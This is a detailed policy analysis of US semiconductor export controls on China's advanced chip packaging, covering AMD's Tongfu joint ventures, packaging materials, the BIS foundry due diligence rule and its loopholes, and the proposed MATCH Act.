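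Wilcox also mentions a plan to install Ascend chips in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government announced in May 2025 and withdrew within a day under US pressure. This is weak evidence of a link, because finished accelerators don't need a packaging plant nearby.

The licence covers the technology AMD was using at the two plants when it sold them, mainly methods for attaching dies to a substrate. These methods are still useful because an accelerator's interposer must also be attached to a substrate. However, they do not include placing logic and HBM on the interposer, which TSMC does for AMD's MI300X accelerator. Tongfu has probably learned more from ten years of packaging AMD's new processors than from the original documents.

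Wilcox argues that export controls cannot reach technology that AMD has already permanently transferred. This is true of the knowledge itself, but the licence is a promise by AMD and doesn't bind the US government. BIS could try to extend its foreign direct product rules to packaging. To enforce them, it would have to find out what Tongfu does for Huawei, which is harder than writing the rule.

The January 2025 list of approved packagers includes no Chinese company, and Tongfu's Penang plant cannot qualify while it has a Chinese parent. This puts some pressure on Tongfu, but the list matters to designers and foundries that follow US rules. It doesn't stop Tongfu from packaging a die that SMIC made for Huawei.

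### Why sanctions would also hurt AMD

AMD bought $1.5 billion of services from the joint ventures in the first nine months of 2025, 25% more than in the same period of 2024. If BIS put Tongfu and the ventures on the Entity List, AMD would probably need licences to send them dies, test software and technical data. AMD could lose the packaging for many of its main processors while its rival Intel carried on as before.

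Wilcox says no other supplier could take on this volume. That is very plausible for the first year, because AMD would have to find free capacity and qualify each product at a new plant. Over several years, ASE or Amkor could build the capacity if AMD committed to using it.

Tongfu depends on AMD as well. AMD buys about $2 billion a year from Tongfu, around two-fifths of Liao's estimate of the company's revenue. Tongfu therefore has a strong reason not to risk the relationship for Huawei's sake, and AMD has some bargaining power. BIS could use this dependence by letting AMD keep sending work to the two plants on condition that they reject restricted accelerators and allow an outside auditor to check. Tongfu could still serve Huawei from its other plants, so such a deal would do more to protect AMD's technology than to limit Huawei's output.

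A full listing of Tongfu would hurt AMD immediately, but its effect on Huawei is doubtful. SJ grew quickly while on the Entity List, and Tongfu would have idle machines and staff to offer Huawei once AMD's orders stopped.

### Film, glass cloth and substrates

Asia Times describes Chinese packaging as "relatively immune to US technology blocks" because China already has a large packaging business and sophisticated technology. This is fair for assembly, but less so for materials.

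The substrate under an accelerator starts as a stiff core of glass cloth soaked in resin. The manufacturer presses a thin insulating film onto both sides, drills tiny holes with a laser, plates copper wiring on top and then repeats the process for each layer. The film must be smooth enough for very fine wires. The glass must expand very little when heated, because a large substrate that warps will break the connections to the interposer.

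| Material | Main foreign suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Build-up film | Ajinomoto of Japan, which makes nearly all of it | substitutes at an early stage |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Nittobo of Japan, the dominant supplier | smaller producers trying to qualify |
| Finished substrates | Ibiden of Japan; Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus of Taiwan | Shennan Circuits and Access are expanding |
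| Temporary glues, underfill and moulding compounds | mostly Japanese companies | Dinglong, PhiChem, Darbond and others |

Companies in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea earn 88% of the world's revenue from advanced substrates, according to Whitney and colleagues. The figure probably refers to package substrates, which are what the companies they name, such as Unimicron, make. This is somewhat uncertain because they discuss package substrates together with gallium arsenide and silicon carbide, which chips are made from rather than mounted on.

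The film and the glass cloth look like the strongest foreign bottlenecks in packaging. Each comes mainly from one Japanese company and is hard to replace quickly. Liao notes that new packaging materials have to pass long tests under heat, moisture and mechanical stress before customers will trust them with an expensive chip.

They would still be hard to use against Huawei. A substrate for a large package measures about 75 mm by 75 mm. If Huawei makes 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, all on substrates of that size, it will need about 8,400 m² of substrate, slightly more than the area of a football pitch. Assuming 16 layers of film per substrate, it will need about 135,000 m² of film. Substrate makers also use the film for PCs, servers and network equipment, so a supplier in China could divert this much from ordinary orders or stockpile it in advance. Inspectors also couldn't estimate the number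 of accelerators from the amount of film as they could by counting HBM stacks, because a roll of film doesn't correspond to a fixed number of accelerators.

Any such control would also depend on Japan, because the film's makers are Japanese and the United States would have a weaker legal claim over a chemical film than over Korean memory made with American machines. Japan would lose sales of a product that has many harmless uses.

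China is also looking for alternatives to these materials. Several companies, including the display maker BOE, are developing substrates made of solid glass, work that could draw on the country's experience with large screens. Liao considers this an early-stage technology with unsolved problems in drilling, plating and yield.

### Do controls speed up China's self-reliance?

Whitney and colleagues argue that US controls could weaken the American chip industry. They describe two ways Chinese companies respond. The first is to "design out" American products by buying the same kind of machine or part from a Chinese, Japanese or European supplier. The second is to "design around" a controlled technology so that they no longer need it. Advanced packaging is their main example of designing around.

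They argue that Chinese chipmakers normally prefer the best tools, many of which are American, but that controls make those tools risky to choose, even where they remain legal, because Washington might restrict them next. In their account, Chinese companies therefore switch to other suppliers, and American toolmakers lose revenue that would have paid for research. In time the Americans lose their technical lead, and the US government loses the leverage that made the controls possible. An employee of a US chip company told the researchers that the October 2022 rules "poured 'jet fuel' on the Chinese innovation economy".

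The study concludes that broad controls on packaging would mostly damage American companies, which do not dominate the field. Two American makers of packaging equipment, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for the study. Both would lose sales under the controls it opposes, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

The main reply is that China was pursuing self-reliance long before the controls. Another CSIS report, summarised in Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024), says that critics wrongly treat Chinese strategy as mainly a reaction to American decisions. It says, for example, that if the United States sold nuclear submarines to China, China would buy them, copy them as fast as it could and give the technology to its own shipyards.

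The history of packaging supports this reply. China's government called for tax benefits for packaging companies in 2011. SMIC and JCET set up SJ Semiconductor in 2014, and the Big Fund paid for most of Tongfu's purchase in 2016, when no US rule restricted packaging. In 2015, the Made in China 2025 plan set targets for replacing foreign chips. Document 79, a secret order to remove American technology from Chinese computer systems, circulated a few weeks before the October 2022 controls. Document 79 is weaker evidence, because the United States had already cut off the telecoms company ZTE for a time and restricted Huawei.

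CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that China spent an estimated $150 billion of public money and aimed to supply 70% of its own chips by 2025, but reached only about 30%. Chinese buyers didn't want inferior products. Chinese toolmakers had 10–15% of their home market before the export controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. The controls gave customers a reason to buy the domestic products their government had been promoting for years.

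The two sides are therefore closer than they seem. Reinsch, who co-wrote the packaging study, wrote in a CSIS column that the controls did not change China's policy but "no doubt accelerated" its efforts. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the delay the controls cause is worth the acceleration. For lithography it probably is, since China still has no EUV machine in production. The case is weaker for packaging because China started closer to the leaders and can buy most of its tools from several countries.

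Nobody can say how much of SJ's growth came from the controls. Its multi-die revenue rose 24-fold in two years, far faster than the world market, as Chinese designers were losing access to Nvidia's chips and to TSMC. But the AI boom began at the same time, and SJ was only starting mass production, so much of the growth would have happened anyway. The most important controls in those years were on chips rather than packaging tools. China already has strong reasons to build its own packaging industry, and further limits on packaging tools would add less to that incentive than the first controls did.

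SJ's research budget suggests that replacing foreign tools is slow. In mid-2026, more than five years after its listing, the company was still testing Chinese machines and materials for grinding, polishing and cutting. It had budgeted about 80 million yuan for this work, out of 2.3 billion yuan for all its current research projects. SJ would probably spend more if it expected to lose its foreign suppliers soon.

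Whitney and colleagues also point out that American toolmakers' sales give the US government data on what Chinese factories are buying. If SJ and JCET switch to Chinese machines, the government will lose that data. A control that drives out American suppliers without stopping the packaging work would therefore make that work harder to monitor.

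## The US foundry due diligence rule

In 2023 and 2024 TSMC made logic dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and the dies ended up in Huawei's Ascend accelerators. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei got 2.9 million of them. TSMC could not have sold the dies to Huawei directly, because Huawei had been under a strict US export ban since 2020. In January 2025 BIS responded with the foundry due diligence rule, which requires foundries and packaging companies to treat any advanced logic chip as a restricted AI chip until a company that BIS trusts confirms that it isn't one.

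### How Huawei got dies from TSMC

According to a letter that the House Select Committee on China (2026) sent to BIS in August, Sophgo ordered the wafers, worth roughly $500 million, as if they were for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei.

The $500 million and 2.9 million die figures both come from SemiAnalysis, so they are not independent evidence, but they are consistent. At an illustrative price of $10,000 a wafer, $500 million would have bought 50,000 wafers, each of which would have had to supply 58 good dies. A wafer holds about 106 dies, so 58 good ones is a believable yield for a large die on a mature TSMC process.

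The diversion came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights found TSMC's die inside a Huawei processor. TSMC stopped making the chips and has since cut ties with other customers over similar concerns. It could face a penalty of $1 billion, which matches the legal maximum of twice the value of the transactions. In August 2026 the committee still described the penalty as a possibility. BIS added Sophgo and 15 other companies to the Entity List in January 2025, alongside the new rule.

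From October 2023, BIS guidance told foundries to treat a package with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign. The Ascend die probably had fewer. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also makes on a 7 nm process, has 54 billion transistors on 826 mm², and at the same density a 665 mm² Ascend die would have about 44 billion. In the January 2025 rule, BIS (2025) acknowledged that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the limits in 3A090. It added that contracts may stop a foundry from analysing a customer's design files, and that a chip's performance is hard to judge from those files anyway. A foundry that sells unpackaged dies also cannot see what the packaging company will put beside them.

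### What the rule presumes

The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. It covers logic chips made on a 16/14 nm or finer process, and any logic chips with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors. When a foundry or packaging company exports such a chip, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a, the most restricted tier, and is meant for data centres. Unless the company overcomes that presumption, it needs the same licence it would need to export an actual AI accelerator.

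The presumption does not apply to anyone else, such as distributors or server makers. It covers unpackaged dies and transfers within a country, so a foundry in Taiwan cannot avoid it by delivering to a customer in Taiwan.

A foundry or packaging company can overcome the presumption in three ways:

| Who vouches for the chip | What they state | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorised designer | The chip's computing power and performance density, showing that it is outside 3A090.a | BIS lists approved designers by name; authorised ones must be based in Taiwan or a partner country |
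| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself | The transistor count of the finished package and, in some cases, that it has no HBM | The packaging site must be outside China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes |
| An approved OSAT that packages the chip | The same as the foundry | BIS lists approved OSATs by name |

A foundry cannot rely on a customer's own statement unless the customer is an approved or authorised designer. Before the rule, BIS had to show that a foundry knew or should have suspected that a customer was lying. Now the foundry needs a valid statement before it ships, so what it suspected matters less.

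The presumption makes no difference to Nvidia's accelerators, because Nvidia cannot truthfully state that they are outside 3A090.a. TSMC ships them under a licence or a licence exception. One exception, called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, lets exporters send restricted chips to private companies outside the embargoed countries for development, production or storage.

### Counting the transistors

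BIS based the second and third routes on the process and the transistor count because companies can check both. The foundry knows which process it used, and it can work out the count with the packaging company. The rule defines the count like this:

approximated transistor count of a die = transistor density of the process × area of the die

The transistor count for a package is the sum of the counts for all the advanced logic dies in it. Suppose a foundry makes a 200 mm² die on a process with 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The die counts as 22.6 billion transistors, and a package with two of them counts as 45.2 billion, even if each die is below the limit by itself. BIS wanted to prevent customers from ordering dies just below the limit from one company and paying another to join several of them in a package.

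The formula gives an upper bound on the transistor count, since real chips never fill their whole area at the maximum density. If that bound is slightly over the limit, the company may instead use standard design software to estimate the count from the design file.

A package passes the test if it meets either of these conditions:

- It has fewer than 30 billion transistors, with or without HBM.
- It has no HBM, and it has fewer than 35 billion transistors if the export takes place in 2027, or fewer than 40 billion if it takes place in 2029 or later.

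On the process with 113 million transistors per mm², 30 billion transistors take up about 265 mm² of logic. On the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, they take up only 134 mm², so the same limit allows less logic area as processes improve. The higher limits for later years partly offset this, but only for packages without HBM.

A package with 28 billion transistors and HBM passes in every year because it meets the first condition, which applies with or without HBM. A package with 36 billion transistors and no HBM fails the first condition. In 2027 it also fails the second, which has a limit of 35 billion, so the exporter needs a licence unless an approved or authorised designer vouches for the chip. In 2029 the limit is 40 billion, so the package passes.

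| Package | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 billion transistors, HBM | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| 33 billion, no HBM | fails | passes | unclear | passes |
| 36 billion, no HBM | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| 36 billion, HBM | fails | fails | fails | fails |

The text sets no separate limit for 2028. Read literally, it would allow a foundry to export a 33-billion-transistor package in 2027, prohibit the same export in 2028 and allow it again in 2029. BIS almost certainly didn't intend that, and probably meant the 35 billion limit to last for two years.

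The drafting has other faults. The introduction to the rule says that a chip *above* the limit is presumed to be restricted, but the last paragraph of the legal text applies the presumption to packages *below* 30 billion. The licence table originally applied the regional stability control, the main reason for requiring a licence, to everything in 3A090 except 3A090.a, the part that mattered. BIS corrected the table in February 2025 in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), but did not correct the faulty paragraph or add the missing year. A foundry can guess what BIS meant, but in a dispute over a large penalty its lawyers could rely on the literal text.

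### Is 30 billion the right number?

BIS judged it "very unlikely" that a package under the limit is an advanced AI chip. That is true of chips now on sale, but less so of chips deliberately designed to stay under the limit. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and scores about 15,800 on the scale BIS uses for computing power. A chip with 28 billion transistors and the same computing power per transistor would score about 5,500, above the 3A090.a threshold of 4,800. With the H100's performance density, even a chip with about 8 billion transistors could qualify under the rule's second threshold, which starts at 1,600.

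Such a chip would still legally need a licence, because passing the transistor test removes only the presumption, but the foundry would have no particular reason to look further. The method is expensive, because a buyer would need about three of these packages to match one H100, with more assembly and more links between chips. Even so, allowing HBM under the first condition is a strange choice, because SemiAnalysis believes Chinese companies bought packages with HBM and little computing power in 2025 to get the memory.

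A lower limit would catch many ordinary products. Apple's M4, a processor for laptops and tablets, has 28 billion transistors. BIS therefore had to choose between missing small accelerators and requiring paperwork for many consumer chips, and it mostly chose to miss the accelerators.

### What each company must record

The initial list of approved designers has 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Sony, and less obvious ones such as Boeing and the payments company Block. The list of approved OSATs has 24, including ASE, Amkor, Samsung, Intel and TSMC. No company with a Chinese parent can join either list, which excludes Tongfu's Malaysian plant. BIS reasons that such companies could face heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

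Most designers are on neither list. To avoid stopping their business, BIS created a category of authorised designers. An authorised designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of the partner countries, must not be located in an embargoed country or have an ultimate parent there, and must agree to provide the foundry with information for BIS.

| Company | What it must collect or provide | What goes to BIS |
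|---|---|---|
| Foundry | A vetting form on each authorised designer | A report every quarter on the presumed or actual AI chips it made for authorised designers |
| Authorised designer | Its identity, product names and answers for the form | Nothing directly; the foundry reports it |
| Approved designer | A datasheet or other statement of the chip's performance | Changes in the facts behind its listing |
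| Approved OSAT | A statement of the transistor count and, where relevant, the absence of HBM | Changes in the facts behind its listing |

Each quarterly report gives the designer's name, address and contact, the products and model numbers, and the number of chips sold. It is due within about a month of the end of the quarter. Foundries do not have to report on approved designers. Under the general US export rules, companies must keep their vetting forms, and the records of any application to join a list, for five years.

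The vetting form has 21 yes-or-no questions. Some would expose a crude shell company, such as whether the customer has no website, a phone number from a different country or an invalid address. Others take more work to answer, such as whether the customer's senior managers overlap with those of a company on a US restricted list, whether it is ordering more chips than a firm of its size could use, and whether it is paying more than the market price. If any answer is yes, the foundry must resolve the concern before proceeding with the sale.

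BIS expected the rule to produce 375 more licence applications a year, as well as 1,704 other submissions that would take companies 385 hours in total, or about 14 minutes each. That may be long enough to fill in a form, but it is too short to trace the ownership of a well-disguised front company. Either BIS left this kind of investigation out of its estimate or it expected companies to do little of it.

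### How a packager joins the list

A packaging company that wants approved status has to go through these steps:

1. It checks that it is eligible. It must already design, assemble, test or package chips, or have credible plans to do so, and neither it nor its ultimate parent can have its headquarters in an embargoed country.
2. It sends BIS the addresses of all its sites and a description of its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, including any relationship with a government or military organisation.
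3. It lists the advanced chips it expects to handle, with their performance, export classification and known end uses.
4. It explains how it will keep records, and a person with legal authority signs a promise to follow the rules.
5. It agrees to let US officials inspect its sites.
6. A committee of several US agencies reviews the application. It considers the company's compliance record, its foreign relationships and the export controls of its home country, and may ask for an inspection first.

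A refusal creates no new licence requirement, so an honest company loses little by applying. BIS can suspend or remove a listed company at any time.

The right to inspect is the strongest part of the rule, but it does not apply equally to every OSAT on the list. Companies that apply to join must agree to inspections. BIS added the first 24 itself after reviewing public information and government records, so those companies, which do most of the world's advanced packaging, did not have to apply and never gave that consent. The rule provides only for "supplemental outreach" to them, though BIS has other ways to request a visit.

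BIS can also use the quarterly reports to look for odd patterns, such as a small designer whose orders suddenly triple, but it cannot use them to track the dies because packaging companies do not file matching reports. The licence exception for older HBM includes a count of stacks, but the foundry rule has no equivalent count of logic dies, even though Huawei obtained its supply by diverting them. A short quarterly report from each OSAT, listing the number of dies received and packages shipped for each designer, would let BIS compare the two.

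### The deadline of 13 April 2026

The rule was supposed to become stricter on 13 April 2026. Until then, any designer that met the conditions counted as authorised. Afterwards, a designer would also have to apply for approved status, and would lose its authorised status 180 days after applying. The authorised category was temporary and would disappear as BIS approved or refused the applicants.

Six days before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications. BIS expected the extension to bring 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

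Under the new schedule, a designer that applies on the last day can keep its authorised status until the end of June 2027. The delay is understandable, since a rushed review would defeat the purpose of vetting companies. But it means that for almost two years, a designer in a partner country could get chips from TSMC after answering the foundry's questions, without US government review.

### Ways around the rule

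The rule would very probably have stopped Sophgo's orders. Sophgo has its headquarters in China, so it could not have been an approved or authorised designer. TSMC or an approved OSAT would have had to state that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors, but a single 665 mm² Ascend die has more than that. Huawei would have to use a different method next time.

The most obvious way around the rule is a front company in Taiwan, Japan or Europe, with local directors and a real office. Until the end of 2026, such a company can count as authorised, in which case the foundry accepts its datasheet and no transistor limit applies. The only remaining check is the vetting form, which the foundry fills in about a customer it wants to keep. TSMC has good reason to be careful because it faces a possible $1 billion penalty, but a foundry with spare capacity and no recent scandal might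 be less thorough.

Approved designers could also be a problem, though a smaller one. Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek all design chips for other companies, so a foundry that receives an order from one of them may not know whose product it is. These firms have a lot to lose from a false statement, so they are unlikely to commit fraud. The greater risk is that a client has deceived them.

Unpackaged dies are harder to control than finished chips. When a foundry ships a die to an outside packager, the finished package does not yet exist, so any statement about its transistor count can only describe what is planned. The approved OSAT faces the same presumption when it exports the finished chip, which provides a second check, but dies that are diverted on the way to the packager or that the packager sends on avoid it. Dies are also small enough that the 2.9 million Ascend dies, laid side by side,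 would cover less than 2,000 m².

Smaller chips pass the test more easily. SemiAnalysis believes that Huawei gets its network switch chips from TSMC through shell companies. A 250 mm² switch chip made on the process with 113 million transistors per mm² would count as having about 28 billion transistors, so it would pass. The sale would still be illegal because Huawei is on the Entity List, but the presumption would not help TSMC notice it.

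The rule has the least effect inside China. It formally covers a transfer from SMIC to a Chinese packaging company, but SMIC will not ask BIS for a licence to supply Huawei, and no approved OSAT is involved. The rule can help prevent a repeat of the Sophgo case, but it does not limit what Huawei makes from SMIC's dies.

### Who bears the cost

The rule places little burden on large American designers, because BIS approved them from the start. A start-up that designs a big chip for cars or cameras has to give its foundry much more information and will soon have to apply to BIS. If it is headquartered in a country such as India or Israel, its treatment depends on how BIS has grouped that country, regardless of what the company itself is like.

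Packaging companies on the list gain business because a designer without approved status needs one of them to vouch for its chips. This disadvantages competent packagers that BIS left out, but they can apply to be added. Chinese-owned packagers are permanently excluded and could lose work even on chips unrelated to AI. These effects are reasonable for a rule meant to prevent diversion, but they would be less so if BIS took years to answer applications from companies in friendly countries.

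Chinese designers of ordinary chips could at first continue much as before. Xiaomi's XRING O1 phone processor, which TSMC makes on a 3 nm process, has 19 billion transistors, well below the limit. An approved OSAT could therefore confirm the transistor count of a chip like it, and BIS did not have to decide whether to trust Xiaomi.

In its latest changes, made in November 2026, BIS reduced the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries that face a licence requirement for AI chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and it depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. BIS wants to review companies from those countries itself before they use advanced factories elsewhere.

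South Korea expects to lose business as a result. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes how chip companies used the approved-OSAT route to process orders from designers in third countries quickly, and reports concern about the effect on Samsung's foundry and on Korean packagers. According to the article, the US wants to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through paper companies abroad. The objection is fair for honest customers, but a paper company could use the fast route as easily as a real one, because checking a chip's transistor count does not establish who owns its designer.

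### Was the rule in force?

For a year and a half it was unclear whether foundries still had to follow the rule, because BIS had divided the law between two regulations. The foundry rule presumes that a chip belongs in 3A090.a, but it does not itself require a licence. The worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a chips came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in the same week of January 2025 to create a licensing system for AI chips.

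On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it. If that included the worldwide licence requirement, a foundry still had to presume that a die was an AI chip, but it no longer needed a licence to export the die to many countries. A foundry might therefore be able to ship a die to a front company in Singapore without a licence, although it would still need one to ship the die directly to China.

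The documents from that period conflict. Under the February 2025 correction, chips covered by the presumption needed a licence worldwide from 31 January 2025, while other 3A090.a chips kept their existing requirements for particular groups of countries. That suggests BIS saw the foundry requirement as separate from the general one. A press release also cannot repeal a regulation. In April 2026, almost a year after the announcement, BIS formally extended the deadline for authorised designers, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought the rule was no longer in force.

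But BIS did not say so in the guidance it published on 31 May 2026, which dealt with a different part of the same provision, the licence requirement for companies with headquarters in China and their subsidiaries abroad. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, this requirement dated from 2023, the AI Diffusion Rule had moved it to a new place in the regulations, and BIS was now confirming that it was still in effect. The guidance did not mention the foundry rule, which left that rule's status in doubt. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the guidance contained no due diligence requirements for chip producers.

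Members of Congress from both parties pressed for an answer. In early June lawmakers called for tighter rules on contract chipmakers that supply Chinese companies' overseas units. On 17 June BIS published answers to common questions, which again did not address foundries. The file's name originally began with "fdd-faqs", apparently for "foundry due diligence", but BIS later changed it. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed this out in a July letter, released through the Senate Banking Committee (2026), and asked for every draft of the document. The original name is a reason to suspect that BIS had prepared an answer about foundries and withdrawn it, but it doesn't show what that answer was.

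Warren argued that the administration had "inadvertently stripped" the rule of the licence requirement that made it effective. Three days before the letter, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had testified that a manufacturer would break US rules if it supplied advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company. According to Warren, Kessler did not confirm that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement. Kessler's answer was correct but did not address the purpose of the requirement, which is to make a foundry check a customer before it knows that the customer is a front. Warren also asked for the foundries' quarterly reports and any advice that BIS had given them since May 2025, which would show whether the companies were still following the rule.

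John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, took a milder view in August. He supported ending the AI Diffusion Rule and called the foundry problem an ambiguity. To the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the foundry rule, but they might stop, or might use the uncertainty as a defence if BIS later tried to punish them. Moolenaar suggested that BIS either publish guidance confirming the worldwide requirement or formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and OSATs.

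Moolenaar's account of the foundries' behaviour is plausible. TSMC would risk a lot for little gain if it relaxed its checks while a penalty was pending. There is no public evidence that the ambiguity led anyone to divert dies, though Moolenaar thought it worth asking BIS whether it had found any cases. Warren's legal argument was still important, because a control is weak if it depends on the caution of one recently embarrassed company.

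The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) settled most of the dispute on 19 November 2026, when its rule on remote access took effect. BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and, in the same document, tightened the presumption that foundries and packagers face. That change would have made no sense if the presumption no longer applied, so the foundry rule is in force. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, which may explain why it went further than the guidance BIS had been willing to publish.

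The worldwide licence requirement is less certain. Morrison Foerster reports that the new rule restores the earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, including China, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The foreign direct product rule still gives the United States authority over a chip TSMC makes for a customer anywhere, but that authority doesn't by itself mean the chip needs a licence. Neither the law firm's list of the main changes nor BIS's summary includes the separate worldwide requirement for foundries that Moolenaar proposed.

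If there is none, the remaining gap is that a foundry may fail to discover the Chinese owners of a front company in a country that needs no licence, such as Taiwan or Japan. Singapore and Malaysia, the two countries that worried Warren, are now covered. BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027 and could close the gap by adding one sentence.

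## The MATCH Act: controlling tools, parts and servicing

The foundry rule has little effect on an accelerator that SMIC, CXMT and a Chinese packaging company make together, because no exporter handles the finished chip. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill that Congress was close to passing in December 2026, would apply earlier in the process. It would restrict chipmaking machines, their spare parts and the engineers who maintain them.

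On 2 April 2026, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) with ten cosponsors from both parties, including Moolenaar. Eleven days later, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a similar bill, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

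### Machines, plants and parts

The bill would stop listed machines from going anywhere in China. It would also stop almost any equipment, listed or not, from going to particular Chinese plants.

A machine belongs on the list if the United States can claim authority over it and no Chinese company makes a comparable one in high volume. Under the Senate bill, a Chinese alternative meets that standard only if Chinese producers can supply 75% of demand from China and the other restricted countries, with a tool that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would buy as willingly as the market leader's.

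Both April bills also put four groups of machines on the list from the start:

- immersion DUV lithography machines, which print finer lines by putting water between the lens and the wafer
- machines that etch or fill TSVs
- cryogenic etchers, which cut very deep holes at low temperature
- machines that deposit cobalt

The House bill includes these machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Overlay is how accurately a machine lines up one pattern with the one beneath it. Existing controls often apply only to machines that meet a performance threshold, so a supplier can sell one that falls just short.

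The restricted plants include any in China that make advanced chips, except existing foreign-owned ones such as Samsung's. They also include all plants of SMIC, CXMT and the flash memory maker YMTC, and those of Chinese toolmakers. This last group matters because Naura and other Chinese toolmakers are trying to replace foreign machines, and many of their products may still need foreign parts.

A part can go on the list by the same test as a whole machine. A later version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Baumgartner proposed in June as an addition to the annual defence bill, tells the agencies to assess these parts in particular:

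| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Electrostatic chuck | holds the wafer flat with an electric charge |
| DUV light source or laser | supplies the light for lithography |
| Optics | focus the pattern onto the wafer |
| Radio-frequency power generator | powers the plasma in etching and deposition machines |
| Impedance matching network | keeps that power from reflecting back to the generator |

The amendment does not restrict these parts automatically. But if the agencies leave one off the list, they must explain why and certify that the government has no information suggesting it belongs there.

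"Servicing" covers installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and maintenance advice, whether in person or remote. Under the April bills, an engineer would need a licence to do any of this for a restricted plant, and the government would refuse to grant one.

### Whether it reaches packaging tools

No version names hybrid bonders, wafer grinders, dicing saws or the machines that stack memory with solder. TSV tools were the only packaging equipment in the original list, and Baumgartner removed them when he rewrote the bill for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. His rewrite, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), is dated 20 April. The June amendment keeps most of its changes.

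| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | Rewritten House bill, 20 April | Defence bill amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| All TSV tools listed | yes | yes | no | no |
| Exports to restricted plants | refused | refused | normally refused | normally refused |
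| Servicing at restricted plants | refused | refused | needs a licence | needs a licence |
| Business partners of SMIC and Huawei | restricted | restricted | not restricted | not restricted |
| Expires | after 5 years | never | after 5 years | after 5 years |

The later versions replace the four named groups with entries 3B001, 3B002 and part of 3B993 from the existing export control list. The part of 3B993 seems to cover less precise immersion lithography machines, with the overlay limit removed, so those machines probably remain covered. A TSV tool is now certain to be covered only if it meets the specifications in one of these entries. The original wording would have covered TSV etchers that work slightly too slowly to fall under the December 2024 controls, but the new wording leaves them out unless the agencies add them.

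CXMT's own plants are restricted, so a supplier could not send it a TSV etcher or a bonder even if neither machine was on the list. The restriction would cover the Japanese TSV equipment that CXMT could still buy in 2025.

For packaging companies, the more important change was to the list of covered plants. The original House bill covered any plant that SMIC or Huawei had ever owned or controlled, or that manufactured at their direction. It would have cut off SJ Semiconductor, in which SMIC held a majority stake until 2021, and any company that packages Ascend chips at Huawei's direction. The rewritten bill dropped this language and no longer names Huawei. SJ, JCET and Tongfu could therefore keep buying bonders and grinders, unless the agencies listed those machines or decided the companies' plants make advanced chips.

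The agencies might decide that a plant that stacks HBM produces advanced chips. The bill uses BIS's definition of an advanced chip, which since December 2024 has counted the memory in a whole stack, so a packaging company that turns ordinary DRAM dies into HBM is arguably producing one. But the company could reply that it only assembles dies that someone else made, and the bill does not settle whether that counts as production.

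The controls on toolmakers could also affect packaging. Naura makes TSV etchers and Hwatsing makes grinding and polishing machines, and both would lose access to foreign parts. A plasma etcher needs a power generator and a chuck whether it is cutting transistors or TSVs. If Naura cannot buy good ones, Chinese packagers will have fewer alternatives to imported tools. The parts controls would take longer to affect packaging than a ban on the tools themselves, and their effect depends on how many of the parts China can already make.

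### What happens if allies do not align

American toolmakers already face stricter rules than some of their foreign competitors, and the bill is meant to close that gap. Under the June amendment, the process would run as follows:

1. Diplomats start asking allied governments to match the US controls as soon as the bill becomes law.
2. Within 90 days, the Commerce and State Departments identify the machines and plants to restrict, in consultation with allies.
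3. Within 240 days, they either certify to Congress that every supplier country has matched the controls or name those that have not.
4. For the countries they name, the Commerce Department extends US controls to the machines, parts and servicing that those countries' companies supply.
5. BIS writes to the heads of foreign toolmakers to explain the rules and the penalties.
6. If a country later adopts matching controls, the agencies can lift the US ones. If it weakens its own again, they have 60 days to reimpose them.

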